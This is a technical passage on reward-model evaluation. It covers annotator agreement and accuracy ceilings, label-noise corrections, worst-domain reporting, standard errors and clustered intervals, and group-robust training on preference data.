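Many real disagreements involve both. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI study of reward models, includes two summaries of a Reddit post about wedding planning. One covers the main points but wrongly implies that the writer is unsure whether to try on dresses. The other is accurate but misses the main points. Four labellers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one.

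Asking the same person twice helps to separate the causes of disagreement. *Consistency is Key* (2023) recommends this and finds that researchers in natural language processing almost never report the results. Suppose two people agree on 72% of pairs, while one person asked twice, without remembering the first answer, makes the same choice on 90%. Then 10 of the 28 points of disagreement between people come from inconsistency and 18 from lasting differences. Some of those lasting differences may be mistakes, since a labeller who believes a popular myth will choose the wrong answer both times.

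Another test is to have labelers discuss their choices. The OpenAI researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest summary pairs and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% when they discussed the comparisons. Oversights probably caused much of their disagreement, although people may also give way to each other in discussion.

In PPE, Frick and colleagues keep taste and fact apart by scoring human votes and program-checked answers separately.

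### Agreement rates in the original studies

Annotator agreement is the chance that two people labelling the same pair choose the same answer. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports it for two groups of labellers, and Zhou and colleagues report it for both halves of RMB. Here are their rates with those from the summarization study:

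| Material | Who was compared | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, training data | Hired labellers with each other | 72 |
| Reddit summaries from one model | Researchers with each other | 73 ± 4 |
| Reddit summaries from one model | Labellers with researchers | 77 ± 2 |
| Instructions for InstructGPT | Labellers who supplied the training data | 72.6 ± 1.5 |
| Instructions for InstructGPT | Labellers who did not | 77.3 ± 1.3 |
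| RMB, helpfulness | Students | 70 |
| RMB, harmlessness | Students | 86 |

These agreement rates depend on the comparisons as well as the labellers. In the summarization study, agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

Agreement rates also depend on how ties are counted. When the OpenAI researchers compared their own judgements with the labellers', they dropped every pair on which either person was indifferent. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), which evaluates early Tülu chat models, gives half a point when one of two annotators calls a tie, and reports 72% agreement under that rule.

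The rule for handling ties can easily move the agreement rate by several points. For example, two labellers might judge 100 pairs of answers. They both pick an answer on 70 pairs and agree on 52 of those. On another 20 pairs, one of them calls a tie, and on the other 10 both do. Dropping every pair with a tie gives 52 out of 70, or 74%. The half-point rule, which counts a tie by one labeller as half an agreement and a tie by both as a full one, gives 72%. If both labellers had to choose and flipped a coin when indifferent, they would agree on about 67%. An accuracy ceiling calculated from the 74% applies only to a test that leaves out the same ties.

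Some papers report Cohen's kappa instead of raw agreement, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to such measures, warns that raw agreement can make labels look more reliable than they are. For pairs shown in random order, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is $2A - 1$, where $A$ is the raw agreement. Raw agreement of 72% gives a kappa of 0.44. The formulas below use raw agreement.

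Indirect evidence suggests that Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data is noisy. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) describes reward models trained on four preference datasets in which some labels were deliberately flipped. Confidence fell faster in models trained on Anthropic's data and on chatbot votes than in the others. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that the Anthropic labels were noisier to begin with.

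### Why agreement is not the ceiling

For preference pairs, a short calculation shows that the highest accuracy noisy labels allow can be as low as the rate at which annotators agree with each other, but no lower. Researchers have often assumed instead that a model can't agree with people more than people agree with each other. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) is that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance.

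Take one pair, and let $m$ be the share of the labeller pool that prefers the more popular answer, so that $m$ lies between 50% and 100%. A model can do no better than to choose the popular answer, which matches a randomly drawn labeller with probability $m$. Two independent labellers agree if both choose the popular answer or both choose the other one, which has probability $m^2 + (1-m)^2$. Averaged over all pairs, the ceiling $C$ and the agreement $A$ are

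$$C = \mathbb{E}[m], \qquad A = \mathbb{E}\left[m^2 + (1-m)^2\right]$$

For any single pair, the difference between the two is

$$m - \left[m^2 + (1-m)^2\right] = (1-m)(2m-1) \ge 0$$

so the ceiling is never below the agreement. For the upper limit, note that the average of $m^2$ is at least the square of the average of $m$. Therefore

$$A = 1 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[m] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[m^2] \;\ge\; 1 - 2C + 2C^2$$

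Solving for $C$ gives the full range:

$$A \;\le\; C \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

An agreement rate of 63% allows an accuracy ceiling anywhere from 63% to 75.5%, depending on how disagreement is spread across the pairs. Suppose instead that agreement is 75%. If people are unanimous on half the pairs and evenly split on the rest, the ceiling is 75%, because even a perfect model will match only about half the labels on the evenly split pairs. If all pairs are equally hard, 85.4% of people prefer the popular answer on each one, so a model that always chooses that answer scores 85.4%.

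Intuitively, two labellers who each occasionally disagree with the majority do so on different pairs, so they disagree with each other more often than either disagrees with the majority. A model that always chooses the majority answer disagrees with a labeller only when that labeller rejects the majority answer.

The derivation assumes that both labellers are drawn independently from one pool, that they must choose one of two answers, and that the test compares the model with one labeller per pair. It also assumes that the agreement rate was measured on the same kind of pairs as the test uses. For the summarization training data, where labellers agreed 72% of the time, the ceiling lies between 72% and 83.2%. For the labellers who supplied InstructGPT's training data, it lies between 72.6% and 83.6%.

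The summarization figures don't fit the cap of 60 to 70% that Lambert and colleagues give for these older test sets. Neither does the 75.7% that hh_rlhf_rm_open_llama_3b scored on the 6,192 pairs of Anthropic's helpfulness test. Unless that model had trained on the test pairs themselves, the ceiling there must be at least about 75.7%. Running the formula backwards, labellers from that pool must then agree at least 63.2% of the time, assuming one person's label per pair:

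$$A \ge 1 - 2(0.757)(0.243) = 0.632$$

The 60 to 70% figure makes more sense if it is actually a range of agreement rates. The accuracy ceiling could then be as high as 72% at 60% agreement and 82% at 70% agreement.

### Models that score above annotator agreement

Published results also contradict the idea that agreement between annotators is the upper limit on a system's score. In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, Boguslav and Cohen (2017) quote six papers that state this claim. They searched for its origin and found no source that establishes it. They also found 20 systems, in six papers, that scored higher than the annotators' agreement.

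Most of their comparisons set a system's F1 score, which combines two kinds of error rate, against kappa. This weakens their evidence because kappa is often lower than raw agreement and so easier to beat. They also searched for counterexamples, so the 20 systems don't show how often systems beat agreement.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided the mismatch by using the same measure for annotator agreement and model performance. They simulated two annotators who labeled each item at random, with probabilities that depended on the item, and trained a simple model on 1,000 of those labels. On new items, the annotators had an F1 score of 0.58 against each other, and the model scored 0.67 against them. The model scored higher because it had learned which label was more likely for each item and always chose it.

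They then varied how noisy the annotators were, how much their standards differed, and how much relevant information the model lacked. The model beat the annotators' agreement in 46 of 54 combinations. Differences in standards widened its lead, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other. It fell below their agreement mainly when it lacked important information and made its choices at random, as the annotators did.

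The summarization study offers a direct test with real reward models. The researchers compared individual labellers with other labellers, with a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model, and with the combined vote of at least three other labellers:

| Summaries compared | Other labellers (%) | Reward model (%) | Combined vote (%) | Upper limit from the formula (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 1.3B model before RLHF | 68.6 ± 1.7 | 70.8 ± 1.8 | 74.4 ± 2.0 | 80.5 |
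| Reddit, 6.7B model before RLHF | 70.8 ± 2.6 | 69.7 ± 1.1 | 73.1 ± 2.9 | 82.2 |
| Reddit, 6.7B model after RLHF | 60.4 ± 5.9 | 62.3 ± 2.1 | 66.0 ± 7.6 | 72.8 |
| News, 6.7B model before RLHF | 66.9 ± 4.3 | 66.5 ± 1.3 | 74.5 ± 6.8 | 79.1 |

The reward model does about as well as a single labeller, and its small leads are within the margin of error. The combined vote does better than a single labeller in all four rows, though only the first row has enough data to be convincing. A model that reproduced this vote would therefore score above the agreement rate.

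Agreement is lowest for summaries from the policy trained with RLHF, although that estimate is very uncertain. If the drop is real, a reward model's accuracy can fall as the policy trains because the policy's answers become harder for anyone to tell apart.

*HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following, has four human choices for each pair of responses. On average, a person agreed with the remaining labellers 67.0% of the time, and an automatic judge agreed with them 67.4% of the time. The judge had the higher agreement rate in 7 of 11 categories. Human agreement ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% by category, so a score of 65% would be above human agreement in the lowest category and well below it in the highest.

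InstructGPT's reward models had 72.4% accuracy on the labellers they were trained on, and those labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Anyone who took the agreement rate for the ceiling would have concluded that the models had nothing left to learn, although they may have been up to 11 points below the true ceiling. A ceiling also applies only to a particular group of labellers, and the same kind of model scored 69.6% on labellers whose choices it had not seen in training.

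### Correcting for wrong factual labels

When one answer is objectively better, the label itself can be wrong. Let $e$ be the share of wrong labels and $t$ the model's true accuracy. The model gets credit when it is right and the label is too, and also when both are wrong, so

$$\text{measured} = t(1 - e) + (1 - t)e$$

Solving for the true accuracy gives

$$t = \frac{\text{measured} - e}{1 - 2e}$$

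With 5% wrong labels, a perfect model scores 95%, and a measured score of 90% corresponds to a true accuracy of 94.4%. Wrong labels also shrink every gap between models by a factor of $1 - 2e$, where $e$ is the fraction of labels that are wrong. If 10% of labels are wrong, a true lead of five points is measured as four.

For a best-of-4 test, suppose that a wrong label marks one of the three inferior answers at random. A model that picks an inferior answer then matches a wrong label one time in three, and the correction becomes

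$$t = \frac{\text{measured} - e/3}{1 - 4e/3}$$

With 5% wrong labels, a measured 70% becomes 73.2%.

Both corrections assume independence, meaning that the model is as likely to err on a pair with a wrong label as on any other. This assumption often fails because people mislabel difficult pairs more often, and models find many of the same pairs difficult. When a language model supplied the labels, the reward model may also share its mistakes. Without independence, we know only that true and measured accuracy on pairs differ by at most $e$. If measured accuracy is 90% and 5% of the labels are wrong, true accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%.

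*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) argues that a model's accuracy against combined human labels can be a lower bound on its accuracy against the unobserved true labels. The formula above gives the same bound for any model that is better than guessing, as long as errors are independent. If the model repeats the labellers' mistakes, its measured score can be higher than its true accuracy.

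Noise in the test labels has a more predictable effect than noise in the training labels. Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels in each dataset, and their reward models kept 79 to 95% of their accuracy. Training averages over many labels, so random errors partly cancel out. Errors in the test labels don't cancel out, so a perfect model would score 70% if 30% of those labels were flipped.

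To estimate $e$, a tester can draw pairs at random from each domain and have experts relabel them without seeing the original label or any model's choice. If they find 10 errors in 200 pairs, the best estimate is 5%, with a plausible range of about 2 to 9%. Checking only the pairs where strong models disagreed with the label finds errors faster, but it overestimates the error rate for the whole test. It also misses the wrong labels that those models agreed with, so correcting only the errors found this way overstates the models' accuracy.

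Zhou and colleagues ran a check of this kind on RMB, whose labels come from language models. On pairs where three people had all made the same choice, the AI judges agreed with them in 76.0% to 97.6% of cases, depending on the method and the task. At the low end, the labels would contradict the unanimous human choice on almost a quarter of the pairs. RMB's human agreement rates of 70% and 86% don't determine its accuracy ceilings, because people did not supply its labels. A reward model that shared the AI judge's preferences could score higher than the formula allows for human labels.

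### Estimating the ceiling from several labels per pair

The range from the formula is often too wide to be useful, and with only one label per pair the formula gives no range at all. PPE, for example, has only one vote per pair. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent judge models' accuracy on those votes clusters in the 60s, but the votes alone can't show whether that is close to the ceiling.

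With several labels per pair, the obvious estimate is the average share of votes for the more popular answer. This is too high when there are few labellers. Suppose that a pair is a pure coin flip, so its ceiling is 50%. Three labellers will be unanimous a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, so the average share is

$$\frac{1}{4} \times 1 + \frac{3}{4} \times \frac{2}{3} = 0.75$$

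Even with ten labellers, the estimate is 62%. The bias arises because the same votes both decide which answer is popular and measure how popular it is. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) estimates upper bounds by comparing individual participants' answers with the combined answers of all participants. If the combined answers include the participant's own, the estimate is biased upward in the same way. According to the paper, its bounds are only estimates, and models may exceed them.

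Splitting the labellers removes the circularity. One group decides which answer is popular, and a person from the other group serves as the test. This is how the OpenAI researchers calculated their combined-vote figures, leaving out the labeller whose choice they were predicting. The result tends to be too low, because a small group sometimes picks the less popular answer by chance. Suppose that 80% of people prefer the popular answer on every pair:

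| Method | Estimated ceiling (%) |
|---|---|
| Average share of the popular answer among three labellers | 84.0 |
| Three labellers decide, a fourth serves as the test | 73.8 |
| True ceiling | 80.0 |

Using both methods gives a rough bracket around the ceiling.

A third labeller makes the estimate of the agreement rate more precise but doesn't narrow the range the formula gives. In both of the earlier cases with 75% agreement, three labellers are unanimous on 62.5% of pairs. Their votes therefore can't distinguish a ceiling of 75%, where half the pairs are coin flips, from one of 85.4%, where all pairs are equally hard. A fourth labeller makes it possible to distinguish them, because four labellers split two against two on 18.8% of pairs in the first case and 9.4% in the second.

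A tester can estimate the ceiling without four labels on every pair, but the pairs that several people label have to be a random sample of each domain. In the summarization project, most pairs had one label, but 10 to 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) later used these overlapping labels to build training sets with different levels of agreement.

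The ceiling also depends on how the test combines labels. If 80% of people prefer the same answer on every pair, the ceiling is 80% against a single person's label but 89.6% against the majority vote of three people. When the OpenAI researchers combined three labels, labellers' agreement with researchers also rose, from 72% to 77%. A ceiling estimated for single labels is therefore too low for a test that uses majority votes.

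*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) shows how uncertain such estimates remain. The data are online comments that people sorted by emotion, with an average of only 3.4 labellers per comment. For a version with seven emotions, different statistical methods put the lowest possible error rate between 25.8% and 39.1%, so estimates of the highest possible accuracy range from 61% to 74%. Inoshita therefore makes only claims that hold under the most cautious estimate. One is that at least about a third of a typical classifier's errors are unavoidable.

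### How pooling hides the ceilings

Suppose that a test consists of equal parts code, where the ceiling is 100%, and writing, where it is 75%. Two models both average 80%:

| | Code | Writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 100 | 75 | 87.5 |
| Model A | 86 | 74 | 80 |
| Model B | 95 | 65 | 80 |

Model A's main weakness is code, where it is 14 points below the ceiling. Its accuracy on writing is lower, but only one point below the ceiling for that domain. Model B is good at code and could gain ten points on writing. The pooled ceiling of 87.5% shows only that each model falls 7.5 points short overall, not how that shortfall is divided between domains.

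One way to show the difference is to report how much of the distance between guessing and the ceiling a model covers:

$$\text{Gap-to-ceiling score} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 50}{\text{ceiling} - 50}$$

Model A gets 36/50 = 72% on code and 24/25 = 96% on writing. Model B gets 45/50 = 90% on code and 15/25 = 60% on writing. If the writing ceiling is 75% because half the pairs are coin flips, Model B's 60% corresponds to choosing the popular answer on 80% of the remaining pairs, and Model A's 96% corresponds to 98%.

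Averaging the new scores breaks the tie, with 84% for Model A and 75% for Model B. But using this average also means choosing how to weight the domains. A point of accuracy on writing now counts twice as much as a point on code, because the distance to the ceiling is half as long for writing. Model B is still the better choice for someone who mainly needs a reward model for code.

A gap-to-ceiling score also depends on how accurately the ceiling is estimated. If the tester knows only that two people agree on 75% of writing pairs, the ceiling could be as high as 85.4%, and Model A's score of 96% on writing could be 68% instead. The tester should report both ends of the range. Inoshita uses a related measure, the unavoidable errors as a share of all the errors a classifier makes. That share ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the estimation method.

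A share above 100% means that the model scored above its estimated ceiling, which can happen only by chance if the ceiling is correct. Inoshita treats this as a warning of an error instead of a sign of superhuman performance. The ceiling may be too low, the model may have seen the test labels, or the tester may have calculated the ceiling for single labels and scored the model against majority votes. On factual pairs, a score clearly above $1 - e$ suggests that the model repeats the labellers' mistakes or that the estimate of $e$ is too high.

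### When a ceiling excuses a bad model

A model that scores 63% on pairs with 63% agreement could be missing half of what there is to learn, because the ceiling might be 75.5%, even though its developer can say that it has reached human level. Agreement may also be low for fixable reasons. *Counting on Consensus* lists vague instructions and poor annotator training as possible causes, alongside real subjectivity. Before accepting a low ceiling, a tester can improve the instructions, relabel a sample and see whether agreement rises.

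A deeper objection is that the ceiling assumes the majority's choice is right. *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) criticises the usual practice of treating differences between labellers as noise around a single truth. When the labels are preferences, that practice can hide a failure that affects a whole group of people.

Suppose that 70% of users like detailed answers and 30% like brief ones. On half the pairs, everyone agrees because one answer is plainly wrong. On the other half, the two groups always choose opposite answers. The best possible model sides with the larger group every time, and its accuracy is

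$$0.5 \times 100\% + 0.5 \times 70\% = 85\%$$

The reward model's overall accuracy equals the ceiling, so its gap-to-ceiling score is 100%. But its accuracy is 100% for the larger group and 50%, no better than guessing, for the smaller one. A policy trained with this model would learn to give everyone long answers.

The ceiling is 85% only because the model doesn't know the user's preference. If the prompt stated it, a model could get every pair right. Testers who record which labeller made each choice can look for groups with shared preferences and report accuracy for each one, which they can't do if they keep only the majority vote.

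## Reporting the weakest domain without being misled by chance

Publishing the lowest domain score next to the average can reveal a weak domain that the average hides. But the lowest score is also the one most likely to be low by chance, so it needs more care than the average.

### Three summaries of the low end

Worst-domain accuracy is the lowest domain score. A low quantile is the score that a chosen small share of domains fall at or below. The mean of the worst share is the average of the lowest scores, for example the lowest third. Investors apply the same calculation to losses and call it expected shortfall.

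In the 2025 RewardBench 2 results table from Malik and colleagues, the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scores 50.0 in precise instruction following, 72.9 in Ties, 77.0 in math, 79.9 in factuality, 94.0 in safety and 96.4 in focus. The worst-domain accuracy is 50.0. The 20th percentile is the second-lowest score, 72.9. The mean of the worst third is (50.0 + 72.9)/2 = 61.5.

| Model | Average | Worst domain | 20th percentile | Mean of worst third |
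|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 50.0 | 72.9 | 61.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.7 | 57.5 | 67.4 | 62.5 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 37.2 | 70.0 | 53.6 |

Gemini scores 7.5 points higher than Skywork on the worst domain but 5.5 points lower at the 20th percentile. With only six domains, a quantile is essentially one domain's score, and it ignores how bad the domains below it are. Its value can also depend on how the software calculates it. Skywork's 10th percentile is 50.0 under one common convention and 61.5 under another, which interpolates between neighbouring scores. Quantiles work better for tests with dozens of domains, and some evidence suggests that they predict training results better than averages do. With six domains, the mean of the worst third is usually more sensible to report alongside the minimum.

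Unlike the other two, worst-domain accuracy sets a floor on average accuracy, however the domains are weighted. A developer who doesn't know the future mix of prompts can therefore treat it as a guaranteed minimum for the average, as long as accuracy within each domain stays the same.

### Worst-group accuracy and its training objective

The general version of this measure, worst-group accuracy, became widely known through work on image and text classifiers. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Most waterbirds in the training set appeared over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 images showed one on land. A network trained in the usual way partly relied on the background, so it reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on its worst group.

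Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a rare group hardly affects it. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$$

Here $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss on group $g$ for a model with parameters $\theta$, and the $q_g$ are weights that add up to 1. The two sides are equal because the weighted loss is highest when all the weight is on the group with the highest average loss. The right side also suggests an algorithm. Each step draws an example from one group and raises that group's weight, with a larger increase for a higher loss. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and adjusts the model in proportion to the group's weight. Groups with high losses gradually come to dominate training.

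The method can fail for large networks, which can fit every training example perfectly. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so the maximum is no more informative than the average. On a dataset of celebrity faces, CelebA, standard training and group DRO both got 41.1% on the worst group of the test set. Sagawa and colleagues fixed this by keeping the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either by stopping early or by penalising large parameters. After tuning both methods, they got these accuracies:

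| Dataset | Average, standard | Average, group DRO | Worst group, standard | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.0 | 93.5 | 63.7 | 91.4 |
| Celebrity faces | 94.9 | 92.9 | 47.8 | 88.9 |
| Sentence pairs | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.4 | 77.7 |

Average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points, while accuracy on the worst group rose by 11 to 41 points. Giving small groups more weight did nearly as well on the two image datasets, but on the sentence pairs it left the worst group at 64.8%, lower than with standard training. Small groups aren't always the hardest, and fixed weights don't adjust for how hard each group is.

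Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant that they tuned. The term compensates for results on small training groups, which tend to overstate how well the model performs. On the bird dataset, it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. The typical sampling error in a test score is also proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of test examples.

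### How much a domain score can vary by chance

A test set is a sample of the prompts that could have been in it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing the standard error of every score, which measures how much the score would typically vary from one such sample to another. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent items, the standard error and the usual 95% interval are

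$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad p \pm 1.96 \times SE$$

Skywork's 50.0% comes from 160 prompts, so its standard error is 4.0 points and its interval runs from about 42% to 58%. The interval for its six-domain average extends about 2.3 points either way, if one treats Ties as an ordinary accuracy. The lowest domain score is therefore more than three times as uncertain as the average.

This formula is unreliable for small domains. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests for which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the truth 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. At a perfect score the formula breaks down altogether. The Ray2333 reward model got all 28 of RewardBench's easiest MT-Bench pairs right, which gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the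 Wilson interval instead, where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 28 correct out of 28, the interval runs from 88% to 100%. They also point out that a benchmark's total size doesn't justify using the simpler formula on its parts, since the estimate for each part depends only on that part's sample.

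Comparing two models takes more data than many people expect. Suppose one model is right on 80% of the pairs in a domain and another on 85%, and each is tested on its own sample. To detect the difference 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, each sample needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.85 \times 0.15)}{0.05^2} \approx 900$$

pairs. The largest domain in RewardBench 2 has 495 prompts.

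Generative reward models add another source of noise because they may give a different verdict on the same pair when run again. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such statistics, notes that scores from two runs of one language model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Miller suggests running the model several times on each question and averaging the scores. In an example where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, a second answer per question cuts the variance of the overall score by a third. More repeats cannot cut it by more than two thirds in total, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

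### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Two models tested on the same prompts tend to find the same ones hard, and a paired comparison takes advantage of this. For each prompt, one subtracts the second model's result from the first's. Prompts on which both are right or both wrong give zero, so only the others matter. If $b$ is the share of prompts that only the first model gets right and $c$ the share that only the second does, the difference in accuracy is $b - c$ and its standard error is

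$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If the 80% and 85% models differ on 15% of the pairs, about 460 shared pairs are enough, instead of 900 for each.

Gemini 2.5 Flash got 57.5% on precise instruction following and Skywork got 50.0%, a gap of 12 prompts out of 160. Treating the two scores as separate samples gives an interval for the gap from −3 to +18 points, which settles nothing. With the individual results, the conclusion would depend on how often the two models disagreed:

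| Prompts that only one model got right | Only Gemini right | Only Skywork right | Chance of so large a gap between equal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 1% |
| 32 | 22 | 10 | 5% |
| 80 | 46 | 34 | 22% |

The last row is roughly what you would see if the models' errors were unrelated. All three rows produce the same two published scores, which is a good reason to publish per-prompt results.

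Comparing many models on a leaderboard also brings back the problem of false alarms. Among the 210 pairs of models in the RewardBench 2 table, a 5% test would find about ten "significant" differences even if all the models were equally good. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the paired analysis to any number of models. In its trial with six language models on 1,497 questions, claims about their ranking held up only if the analysis accounted for both the pairing and the number of comparisons.

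### Several comparisons from one prompt

All these formulas assume independent items. RM-Bench's nine comparisons per prompt aren't independent, because they reuse the same three right and three wrong answers. Its chat domain has 129 prompts and so 1,161 comparisons. If one counts the comparisons as independent, Nemotron-340B's chat score of 71.2 has a margin of 2.6 points. If all nine results for a prompt always came out the same, the margin would be 7.8. The truth usually lies in between, and one can estimate it by adding up the deviations from the average within each prompt before squaring them:

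$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{prompts } j}\Big(\sum_{i \in j}(s_{ij} - \bar s)\Big)^2}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is 1 if comparison $i$ of prompt $j$ is correct and 0 if not, $\bar s$ is the overall accuracy, and $n$ is the number of comparisons.

The correction is often large. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the simple one. On a set of 250 math problems, each translated into ten languages, it was almost twice the simple one. M-RewardBench resembles the second case because each of its prompts appears in 23 languages. Splitting each of RewardBench 2's best-of-4 prompts into three pairs, as *EnGRICH* does, also triples the number of comparisons without tripling the amount of independent evidence.

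Neglecting these corrections seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that a recent study by Messing found that typical evaluations of language models give standard errors 40 to 60% too small. In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, however, even clustered intervals were too narrow when there was little data.

### Why the lowest score is too low

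Suppose a reward model's true accuracy is 80% in each of six domains, and we test it on 100 pairs from each. Each domain's score then has a standard error of 4 points. The lowest of six draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.27 standard deviations below the mean, which here is about 5 points. We should therefore expect the lowest score to be about 75%, even though the model is equally accurate in all six domains.

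| Figure reported | True value | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 80 | 80 |
| 20th percentile | 80 | 77 |
| Mean of worst third | 80 | 76 |
| Worst domain | 80 | 75 |

The bias grows with the number of domains and shrinks with their size. With 49 domains of 58 prompts each, similar in scale to RMB's scenarios, the same uniformly competent model would have an expected lowest score of about 68%. Worst-domain scores from benchmarks with different numbers of domains are therefore not comparable. Small domains are also more likely to come last because their scores vary more by chance. If a model's true accuracy were 80% in every RewardBench 2 domain, the standard error would be 1.8 points in the largest domain and 4.0 in the smallest.

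The bias matters most when the true accuracies are close together. Skywork's score on precise instruction following is 23 points below its next-lowest score, nearly four standard errors of that difference. Chance can't plausibly explain this gap, so the domain is its weakest, and picking out the lowest score has introduced little bias.

### Correcting the lowest score

The simplest correction is to widen the intervals. With six domains, a tester who wants 95% confidence that all six intervals contain the true accuracy for their domain can compute each one at 99.2% confidence, which replaces 1.96 with 2.64. In the example with 100 pairs per domain, the margin grows from 8 points to almost 11. An observed minimum of 75% would then have an interval from about 64% to 86%, which correctly includes 80%.

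Another option is to split each domain's data in half, find the domain with the lowest score on the first half, and report its score on the second. Bad luck on the first half doesn't carry over to the second, so a model with 80% accuracy in every domain will score 80% on average. But each step uses only half the data, and the tester may pick the wrong domain. Suppose one domain is truly at 75%, the other five are at 80%, and each has 100 pairs. Choosing on 50 pairs per domain finds the weak one only about 40% of the time, so the reported score averages 78%. The raw minimum would average 73%. Since the split-half score tends to be too high and the raw minimum too low, a tester can report both as a rough range for the weakest domain's true accuracy.

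Shrinkage moves every domain score toward the mean, by more when the score is noisier:

$$\hat a_d = \bar a + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + SE_d^2}\,(a_d - \bar a)$$

Here $\bar a$ is the mean of the domain scores, $SE_d$ is the standard error in domain $d$, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true accuracies. Subtracting the average squared standard error from the observed variance of the scores gives an estimate of $\tau^2$. Suppose six domains of 100 pairs each score 73, 78, 80, 82, 83 and 84. Their variance is 16.4, and sampling error alone would produce about 15.9. Almost none of the spread is real, so shrinkage moves the lowest score from 73 to 79.8. Nearly all of the spread in Skywork's scores is real, so its score of 50.0 rises only to 51.5.

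Shrinkage gives the best estimates for a set of domains as a whole, but it can hide a serious failure in one small domain. It treats the domains as similar, and there is little reason to think that refusing bomb-making requests is similar to solving algebra problems. For a domain where failure would do harm, it is safer to report the unshrunken score with its interval.

### Noisy labels and different guessing rates

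A domain can also have the lowest score because its labels are noisy or because guessing earns 25% there instead of 50%. The gap-to-ceiling score can correct for both if one replaces 50 with the guessing rate $g$:

$$\text{Adjusted score} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - g}{\text{ceiling} - g}$$

Adjusting for guessing can change which domain looks weakest. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 42.5% on RewardBench 2's precise instruction following and 54.5% in its worst RM-Bench domain. Random guessing would score 25% on the first and 50% on the second, which uses pairs. With ceilings near 100%, the model covered about 23% of the range between guessing and the ceiling on the first and 9% on the second, so the RM-Bench domain is weaker.

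Ties doesn't fit this scheme, because its guessing rate depends on the number of right and wrong answers to each question. For a question with seven right answers and three wrong ones, random scores would rank all the right ones above all the wrong ones once in 120 tries on average. The easiest way to find the guessing rate for such a domain is to run the scoring code on random scores.

Label noise can also change which domain is weakest. The model in the last section scored 86% on code and 74% on writing. If the ceiling for writing is 75%, the model is weaker on code, but if the ceiling is 85.4%, it is weaker on writing.

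The adjustment also magnifies sampling error. With 160 writing pairs, that model's 74% would have a margin of about 7 points. If the ceiling is 75%, the adjustment divides by the 25 points between guessing and the ceiling, which widens the margin to about 27 points, so a tester should calculate the intervals after adjusting. A low ceiling doesn't explain the low scores in precise instruction following, where a program checks the labels, so those scores mostly reflect real failures.

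### Training for the weakest group

Several research groups have applied the worst-group objective to human preferences. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues built it into direct preference optimization and a related method, IPO, in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024). They trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, on survey questions with answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The preferred answer was the most popular one in the country named in the prompt, and the rejected answer was another option chosen at random. Averaged over five training runs, the robust version of IPO had lower loss and higher accuracy on its worst country than plain IPO had on its own worst country.

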